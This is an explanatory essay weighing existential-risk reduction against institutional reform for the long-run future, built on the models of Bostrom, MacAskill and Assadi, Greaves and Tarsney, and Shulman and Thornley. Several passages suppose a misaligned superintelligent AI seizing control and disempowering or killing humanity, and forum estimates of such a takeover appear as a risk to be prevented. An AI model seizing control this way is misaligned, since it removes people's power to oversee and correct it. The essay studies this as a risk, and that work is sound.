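# Better Social Systems or Lower Existential Risk: Which Does More for the Long-Run Future?

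## What exactly is being compared?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important things about them. The usual argument is that humanity could last for millions of years or much longer, so most of the people who will ever live may live in the future, and a small change to how their world turns out could outweigh a large benefit today. People who accept this argument still disagree about where extra effort does the most good. Some would work directly on threats that could end or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, especially misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Others would work on social systems, meaning the institutions, laws, norms and decision procedures people use to govern themselves and coordinate. Deliberate change to these systems is called institutional reform, and it ranges from a new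 voting rule or oversight body to forecasting teams inside a government and agreements between states.

People who prioritize protecting the future against an early end and people who prioritize steering it somewhere better can both accept the main claim of the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing whatever is best in expectation for the long-run course of our descendants' development. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He counted any valuable successors as descendants, whatever their species. His claim covers only good and bad consequences and sets aside other moral considerations.

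### Catastrophe, trajectory and the next dollar

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* gives the standard academic definition, which covers any threat that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or permanently and drastically reduce how well it could go on to develop.

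In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the odd phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" by testing simpler ones. "The human species" is too narrow, because relevantly similar successors could carry on what we value. "Life on Earth" fails too. If people left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well on other planets, Greaves argues, that should not count as an existential catastrophe, because physical location has no moral importance in itself. The end of life from Earth would be an existential catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation survived.

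An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give the example of a misaligned superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as we conserve giant pandas. A permanent worldwide totalitarian regime would be another example.

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. Most proposed trajectory changes involve lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state of society it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi say a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space could become locked in after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work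 people can.

To decide what to fund, we also need to know marginal value, which is the good that the next unit of money or work would do, given what people are already doing. Someone can think extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still think the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere, because many capable people already work on preventing it or because nobody knows how to prevent it.

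The common test for marginal value looks at scale (how much is at stake in a problem), neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and tractability (how much of it extra resources would solve). Stated like that, the test is only a checklist. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has worked on how to set priorities, turned it into three ratios that multiply:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
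| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources |
| **Product** | **good done ÷ extra unit of resources** |

The middle quantities cancel, leaving marginal value. Suppose, for illustration, that solving one per cent of a problem is worth 10 units of good, that a one per cent increase in resources would solve 0.05 per cent of the problem, and that the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $100,000 is a one per cent increase, so it does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. If the field already spent $100 million, the same $100,000 would be a 0.1 per cent increase and would do 0.05 units.

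People often misapply the test by changing the definition of "the problem" halfway through. Defining a problem twice as broadly doubles the value of solving each per cent of it, but halves the percentage that the same work solves. The two changes cancel as long as all three ratios use the same definition. Switching definitions is a particular danger with social systems. "Bad government" is an enormous problem and "the ballot design of one city" is quite a tractable one, so an advocate who combines the scale of the first with the tractability of the second will get a high but meaningless estimate. Someone could make the same mistake by combining the scale of all existential risk with the tractability of one laboratory safety rule.

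### Ends and means

"Better social systems or lower existential risk" combines two separate choices. The first is about ends, whether to make an existential catastrophe less likely or to improve the futures in which none happens. The second is about means, and comes from a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013). The talk asked whether it is better to do targeted work on specific, foreseen challenges and opportunities that are pivotal, or broad work that builds humanity's capacity to handle whatever challenges and opportunities arise.

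Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of work:

| | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid existential catastrophe** | Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend | Better government decision-making that lowers the risk of war |
| **Improve the futures in which it is avoided** | Rules for settling space | Constitutional reform |

Rules for settling space could matter for the long run because, if whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a few early decisions could fix who controls most of the resources that humanity ever reaches. MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicit temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space, so that people have time to think about how to allocate them. They also suggest that major treaties on space and on digital rights should include reauthorisation clauses, so that the treaties lapse unless their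 parties renew them. Constitutional reform is less targeted. Its advocates hope that a country with better checks on power will deal better with questions that nobody has yet thought to ask.

Three of the four examples in this table are institutional, and the remaining cell could hold an institutional example too. A treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI would fit there, as a targeted measure against a foreseen danger. The same treaty could also go in the bottom row, because MacAskill and Assadi list caps on computing power among the ways to delay lock-in and give humanity more time to deliberate. That is a reason to want caps even if AI posed no threat of catastrophe.

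So the sharpest contrast is between alignment research and constitutional reform, which differ in both ends and means. People arguing about "institutions" in general often switch between constitutional reform and better government decision-making, but the cases for the two depend on different evidence. If the effects of political reforms typically fade within a century or two, the case for constitutional reform as a way to improve the distant future would be much weaker, because the improvement has to last until then or shape something else that lasts. The case for better decision-making as a way to avoid a war in the next fifty years would be little affected, because a foreign ministry that avoids a civilisation-ending war benefits the long-run future even if the ministry is useless again a generation later.

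### Splitting the value of an action

Since a single project can serve both ends, MacAskill and Assadi divide up the value of its effects. Their method compares an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. It uses two quantities for each:

- P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, given action x. P_b is the same probability given the baseline.
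- K_x is the expected value of the future, given action x and given that no existential catastrophe occurs. K_b is the same value given the baseline.

The gain in expected value from doing x, written ΔEV_x, is then

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value a catastrophe-free future would have had without the action. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, which is the change in the value of a catastrophe-free future multiplied by the chance of getting one with the action. If a future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of action x is P_xK_x and that of the baseline is P_bK_b. Adding and subtracting P_xK_b in the difference P_xK_x − P_bK_b gives these two terms.

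A hypothetical reform might raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 81 per cent and make the resulting future 2 per cent better. If K_b is 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.02 = 0.0162. Someone who assessed the reform only by how much it reduces existential risk would miss more than half its value.

The two impacts can also have opposite signs. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a thought experiment in which advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Ignoring other risks, P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The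 existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world is worse off by 0.04 in expectation. Yet anyone who follows Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, must favour the world government.

The verdict depends on the invented numbers. With a 1 per cent risk at stake, the break-even loss is also 1 per cent, so a world government that reduced the future's value by less than that would be worth having. Other dangers do not move the break-even point, provided the government leaves them unchanged. If there were also an independent 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from something else, both impacts would shrink by a fifth and their signs would stay the same. In any real case, the 5 per cent loss would be the hard number to estimate. Historians and political scientists can say something about what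 authoritarian control does over decades, but the whole result depends on a different sort of claim, that the loss persists "at all later times".

The formula also depends on where we draw the boundary of C, the state of existential catastrophe, which is unclear because "drastic" has no agreed threshold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship worth a tenth as much as a good future, and a policy would halve that chance. If the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, the policy's value is all existential impact, equal to 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If it counts as a poor future that avoids catastrophe, the value is all trajectory impact, with K rising from 0.91 to 0.955, a gain of 0.045. The figures differ slightly because the first calculation rounds the dictatorship's value down to zero. The policy is almost exactly as good either way, but the classification determines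 whether its value is credited to lowering existential risk or to improving the trajectory.

### What a footnote did to a debate

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, voted on a very similar question during a themed week. They marked on a scale how far they agreed or disagreed that extra work would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". A footnote explained that "our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish.

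The problem with that footnote came up on the first day, in a written discussion that the week's organiser had set up (Tremlett 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*). Fin Moorhouse, a researcher who works on the long-term future, observed that under the footnote a world of surviving AI systems counts as non-extinction, even if no humans are left. He could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that destroyed the AIs too, and he thought asteroids and the like improbable, so he put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1 per cent this century. In the three-part test, so low a probability limits the scale of the problem, however tractable it is. He also suspected that most work on existential risk was not aimed at preventing extinction in this sense.

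The replies show how much the answers depended on the question's wording. MacAskill proposed asking about a point of no return, at which humans and most other mammals die out and no technologically capable species ever evolves again. He roughly estimated the probability of that this century at 1 to 5 per cent. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considered an engineered pandemic the key scenario because it could kill all humans and leave no AI successors. He doubted that evolution would produce another species with our kind of cumulative technological culture. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought AI successors would probably neither count as life nor matter morally. On that view, a misaligned AI that wiped out the biosphere would cause extinction, and he put the probability of this happening this century at about 90 per cent without a well-enforced moratorium.

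Estimates run from under 1 per cent to 90 per cent, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they attach numbers to different events. Colbourn expects AI to destroy the biosphere by default, and few of the others would go so far. But two donors who both wanted to give everything to alignment research could have voted at opposite ends of the scale, one because she took the footnote literally and counted AI takeover among "futures where we survive", the other because he assumed that "extinction" included an empty world run by machines. Tremlett himself replied that he had not meant to count a world of non-conscious AIs and no humans as survival.

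"Existential catastrophe" fits this case better than "extinction" does, because a takeover that leaves the future nearly worthless counts as a catastrophe whoever survives it. But the classification then depends on a value judgement. Someone who expects AI successors to lead rich conscious lives may regard the same takeover as a dreadful crime followed by a fairly good future. Neither term easily covers the efforts MacAskill mentioned to ensure that a misaligned AI would produce a somewhat better future than it otherwise would, even if it killed everyone. The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* assigns no value to such efforts if every catastrophe has a value of zero.

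Another user, jackva, objected to holding the debate at all. jackva argued that few projects differ predictably in which of the two ends they serve, so settling the question would change little, and that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other things would put people off. The first argument has force against a vote on ends alone, since alignment research, if it works, plausibly both prevents a catastrophe and improves what follows. It has less force when the comparison includes means, because a funder may have to choose between a team of alignment researchers and a campaign for constitutional reform, whether or not each would serve both ends.

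Forum users evidently wanted to have that argument. When they voted on a topic for another debate week in January 2026, the leading proposal listed in Tremlett (2026), *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, was that countering democratic backsliding had become more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns. The runner-up was that policy or institutional approaches to AI safety were more effective than technical alignment work, which compares two means to the same end. The hosts vetoed both. Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, gave no reasons but said that one of the two might still run later in the year. The post then moved on to the third-placed topic, whether an AI future that turns out well for people would by default be good for animals and other beings that can feel.

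## Why would reducing existential risk come first?

The best-known argument for putting existential risk first began as an argument about how quickly to settle space. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) asked what utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should think about starlight that goes unused. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so every year of delay in settling space means less total well-being.

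To estimate the loss from delay, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumed that machinery around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. That gives 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at a time, or roughly 10^38 lives lost per century of delay. He also gave a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would still mean losing more than 10^13 potential lives.

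Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress, although these numbers seem to favour the fastest progress possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the usable resources last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the total. That equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point higher chance of never settling space. So Bostrom held that cutting existential risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that reducing it should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

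That calculation compares the chance of a great future with its starting date and assumes that its quality is fixed. A reform that made each of those billion years 1 per cent better would be worth about as much as the one-point cut in risk. Bostrom's argument therefore shows that safety should come before speed. It would show that safety should also come before institutional reform only if there were some further reason to think that nobody can bring about such a lasting improvement.

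### From large numbers to a priority

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more cautious version that does not assume space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 lives of normal length could be lived on it. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

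Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out the standard argument in steps:

1. Technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI have raised existential risk to a worrying level.
2. Society could lower that risk significantly, for example through technical work on AI safety, preparation for pandemics and efforts to avoid war between great powers.
3. The whole future of humanity is at stake, and it could last millions or billions of years.
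4. Nearly all of that value lies more than a century away.
5. So the expected benefit of reducing the risk is vastly greater than anything the same effort could do for people in the next hundred years.

The fourth step uses a typical lower-end estimate of 10^16 expected future lives and places about 10^8 of them in the next century. The second number looks like a slip, because more than 10^8 people are born every year, or about 10^10 over a century. With that correction, the next century holds about a millionth of the expected lives instead of a hundred-millionth, and the step still works.

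Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers existential risk by one in a million. In expectation it saves 10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10 lives, or ten per dollar. If a very good health charity can save a life for $5,000, the same money would save 200,000 people there, so the programme does 50,000 times as much good. This advantage depends entirely on counting people who do not exist yet. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, and the charity does 25 times as much good.

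Both inputs to the larger figure are uncertain. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in existential risk, and critics object that the expected number of future lives is much lower than 10^16 if later centuries are as dangerous as this one.

Even if we accept the inputs, the argument supports only what Greaves and Tarsney call minimal longtermism. On this view, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to reducing technological risks, but the amount might be under 2 per cent of world output. The argument compares this work with helping people soon, so some other way of helping the distant future could be better still.

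They doubt that there are many such ways because an action's effects become harder to predict the further ahead we look, and most plans for improving the distant future rely on speculative chains of cause and effect. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, whereas a new constitution may not last.

Greaves and Tarsney think better social systems could help lower existential risk. Better education could lead voters to demand better policy on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and more professional forecasters could give earlier warning of what AI will do. They think the direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size isn't. So someone could accept the standard argument that reducing existential risk should be the goal and still choose to work on institutions.

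### If only existing people count

Many people deny that it is a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. Utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so they think extinction is bad because of what it does to those people. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view existential risk is a very important concern but does not completely dominate the others. He added that if people alive now might survive to enjoy an advanced civilisation, a person-affecting utilitarian must also care about how soon it arrives, because people die of old age while they wait.

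In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone at once with probability x, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

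The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The simple model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom let safety improve during a delay, waiting was often better if the initial risk was high, though the wait was usually less than ten years.

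Nick Bostrom has argued that utilitarians should accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. When he counts only existing people, however, his analysis supports delays of just a few years. Replying to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he endorses all things considered. But a donor who finds it even partly convincing has much less reason to treat existential risk as an overriding priority.

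### The ordinary case for spending more

Governments have good reason to do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if we give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue for this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the same cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide to public policy. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then governments should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny cuts in existential risk, and voters would throw out any government that tried.

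Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent a decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so five billion deaths would be more than half of the population. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

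They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

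| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 330 million × 0.00055 = 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 per cent for ten years | $646 billion |

About 80 per cent of that benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even without counting anyone else. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost if we use the government's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk.

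The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley present it as a judgement, and defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their other assumptions, the package would break even if it cut risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly a thirtieth of the decade's risk, which seems a modest reduction to expect from $400 billion.

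The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion about AI by another route. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal how strongly the risk responds to spending, multiplied by the size of the risk and by the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption. Safety spending should then equal 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent of consumption.

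Jones's fuller calculation puts the best amount to spend on reducing the risk at 15.8 per cent of GDP a year under his central assumptions, and at an average of more than 8 per cent across many random combinations of assumptions. These figures, too, exclude any value placed on future generations, but they assume that spending can reduce the risk. In his central case, spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that any amount of spending could remove, and nobody has good evidence for such a number. Jones finds that the best amount to spend can be zero where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

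Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one following strong longtermist principles. Both governments would adopt the cheapest and most effective measures, and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and then a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever came second would reduce it by only 0.25.

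Refuges in which a few people could survive and rebuild are harder to justify this way, since they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists could persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. A strict longtermist may still be unhappy with "almost as much", because the small remaining risk threatens the same 10^16 lives. Shulman and Thornley answer that a democracy would not adopt the stricter policy anyway.

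### Maxipok and the all-or-nothing future

Private donors don't need majority support from voters, and those who accept longtermism want to know the best way to help the distant future. Under the maxipok rule, they would consider only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

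*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. On this view, the value of possible futures clusters near zero and near some high value, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside the two clusters. If so, the main thing we can change is the chance of ending up in the better cluster. Dichotomy would support MacAskill and Assadi's precise form of Maxipok, which says that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, any action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact overall might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

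The better cluster has to be very narrow for this argument to hold. Suppose it runs from 0.9 to 1, where 1 is the best future we could reach. A reform that moved us from 0.95 to 0.96 would then be worth about as much as cutting existential risk by one percentage point. Expecting all surviving futures to be "pretty good" is therefore not by itself a reason to ignore the differences between them.

### Convergence

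One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that decent societies may keep improving until they are nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough to a planet. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 per cent.

Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with power over the whole world. Such a ruler might learn what is morally good and not care. Or he might see that moral arguments would change his mind, and make sure never to hear them.

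A subtler argument for convergence is that people may spend a larger share of their money on moral goods as they get richer. Suppose a woman's utility is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral goods. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the last, while every unit of y adds the same amount. If f(x) = ln x and g(y) = 0.001y, she spends on herself until x reaches 1,000, when another unit would add only 0.001, and spends the rest on moral goods. With a million units to spend, she gives away 99.9 per cent. So in a very rich future, nearly all resources could go to moral goods even if people cared about them only slightly.

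But this only shows that most of the resources will end up with people whose desire for more never tails off, and what they want may not be good. Some may want to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as they can. Many people may each want to be the richest person alive, in which case their combined demand for resources has no limit. Others may have sincere but mistaken moral aims, such as filling space with temples to their god.

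A defender of convergence could plausibly reply that people who want to do whatever is right, and are not attached to a particular cause, will come to agree as they share evidence and arguments. But they could still agree on a mistake, and the reply doesn't address the case of the dictator.

### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also be true because there is a limit to how good things can get. On one such view, the value of an outcome is V = f(total well-being), where f always increases but never passes a ceiling. One example is tanh, which flattens out at 1. If a flourishing society has a total well-being of 2, its value is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. Ten times as much well-being raises that only to 1.00. Almost any large, happy future would then be close in value to the best possible one.

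This fits a common intuition. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, free and very happy, with little suffering among animals or other beings. Few of us would give that up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

But the ceiling must be low enough that most futures get near it and high enough that the world isn't near it already. If the world were already near it, survival would add little. And if the universe contains vast alien civilisations, anything humanity does changes the total only a tiny amount, and even a bending curve is almost straight for such small changes. A future ten times as large would then again be about ten times as good.

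Suffering is the more serious problem, because a limit on how good things can get doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can get. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings who will live very long lives in agony. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or multiply the number of sufferers by ten. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the painless ending is above 90 per cent. (The paper mistakenly reverses this condition, giving it as a chance below 10 per cent.) More agony seems to make things worse no matter how much there already is.

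If badness has no floor, bad futures can vary enormously in value, so they don't cluster near zero. If goodness still has a ceiling, this view may even favour extinction. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if a utopia around one star is already near the ceiling, the worst reachable future is over 10^22 times further from zero than the best one. A more than one-in-10^22 chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation. It is hard to be confident that the chance is smaller than that, because even if miserable beings could otherwise end their own lives, someone might hold them captive.

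### The extremity of the best

Dichotomy could also be true because the best uses of resources are enormously better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilisation that makes valorium has a superb future. If everything else a civilisation might plausibly make is worth less than a thousandth as much, a future without valorium has almost no value by comparison.

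Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is a poor reason to expect future people to choose worthless ones. Nearly all possible arrangements also fail to be cars, yet General Motors makes cars. The relevant comparison is between the best uses of matter and the uses that future people are likely to choose.

The evidence on whether some experiences are far more intense than others is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which would make extreme peaks rarer. The two findings are compatible if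 intensity differs hugely between kinds of experience, such as eating ice cream and holding your newborn child, but only slightly within each kind.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, which suggests we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than our own best. But we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. We didn't evolve to be happy, and selection for terrible pain was stronger than selection for great joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can never gain as much in that time. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, and I see no better option on this evidence.

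### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space, and only some of them may want to make it. The value of the future then depends on the share of resources those groups hold. Suppose they hold 30 per cent, everyone else produces almost nothing of value, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent. Raising their share by one percentage point adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 to expected value, while raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one point adds only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. One of these gains may be easier to achieve than the other, but divided control makes outcomes between the two clusters possible, and people could affect which of them we get.

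This argument is strongest when there are only a few groups. With millions of them, good and bad choices might average out, leaving most surviving futures with a similar value that is hard to change. Surviving until space is divided would then matter most again. But the choices would average out only if they were largely independent, which they wouldn't be if all the groups began with the same laws or the same AI systems.

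MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be very unsure how possible futures are distributed. If you give some weight to the view that they cluster at two extremes and some to the view that they are spread evenly between them, your overall distribution includes many futures in the middle. Dichotomy could still hold if much more were at stake in the cases where it is true, since those cases would then dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better than the rest, and more again to one on which they are ten billion times better. Unless our confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the expected value has no finite limit. They take this as a sign that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to extreme claims.

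Someone could drop Dichotomy and defend a focus on catastrophe by arguing that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reject that argument because they think permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They also point out that it would justify a different rule, maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. Surviving AI systems would count as such a civilisation, as they did under the Forum's footnote, so the rule would give no priority to AI alignment, where many people who worry about existential risk most want to work.

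### What Maxipok's defenders can say

Following maxipok would still mean choosing the world government described earlier, which removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

Defenders of Maxipok can reply that lasting losses as mild as the 5 per cent in that example may be rare. Perhaps most harmful lock-ins would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Suppose instead that the world government has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise does no harm. Expected value is still 0.95, but existential risk rises from 1 to 5 per cent, so a follower of Maxipok would oppose the government. The rule fails only when lasting harms are moderate. The most plausible source of moderate harms is the division of space between groups, because the shares could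 be any size.

Defenders also say that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it should be judged by how often it leads people to good decisions compared with other rules, not by whether it is true. A single example in which it fails doesn't show that another rule would do better. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges" instead, meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These can include existential risks and the rights of digital beings. But to apply this rule, a donor has to estimate how much a legal right would change the value of the whole future, which is usually harder than judging whether a project makes a catastrophe less likely.

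Even the second judgement can be difficult. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the research organisation Forethought's short summary of the paper, objected that we don't know whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous. If we can't tell which of these lowers existential risk, telling people to minimise it gives them little guidance.

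Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia could each promise to avoid actions that might end the world, even if they shared no idea of what it should become. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. This difficulty is a strong objection to plans that would fix the content of a lasting settlement. It has less force against a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, since rivals who signed one would only be agreeing to decide later.

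## How much is lost if humanity survives with flawed institutions?

Someone who gives up Maxipok still needs to know how much we could gain by improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell estimate this in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They approximate the value of the future as S × F, where S (Surviving) is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century and F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it.

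### The model and its numbers

On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the "best feasible" future, the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. S and F correspond to P and K in MacAskill and Assadi's formula, so multiplying them again gives a future with a catastrophe a value of zero. That is a close approximation here, because MacAskill and Trammell count an event as a catastrophe only if it makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They ignore the chance that humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one, because they assume that nothing we do now changes that chance and that it therefore scales the value of every option equally.

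Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so the future is worth 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point brings that to 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point brings it to 0.088, a gain of 0.008, which is 8 times as much.

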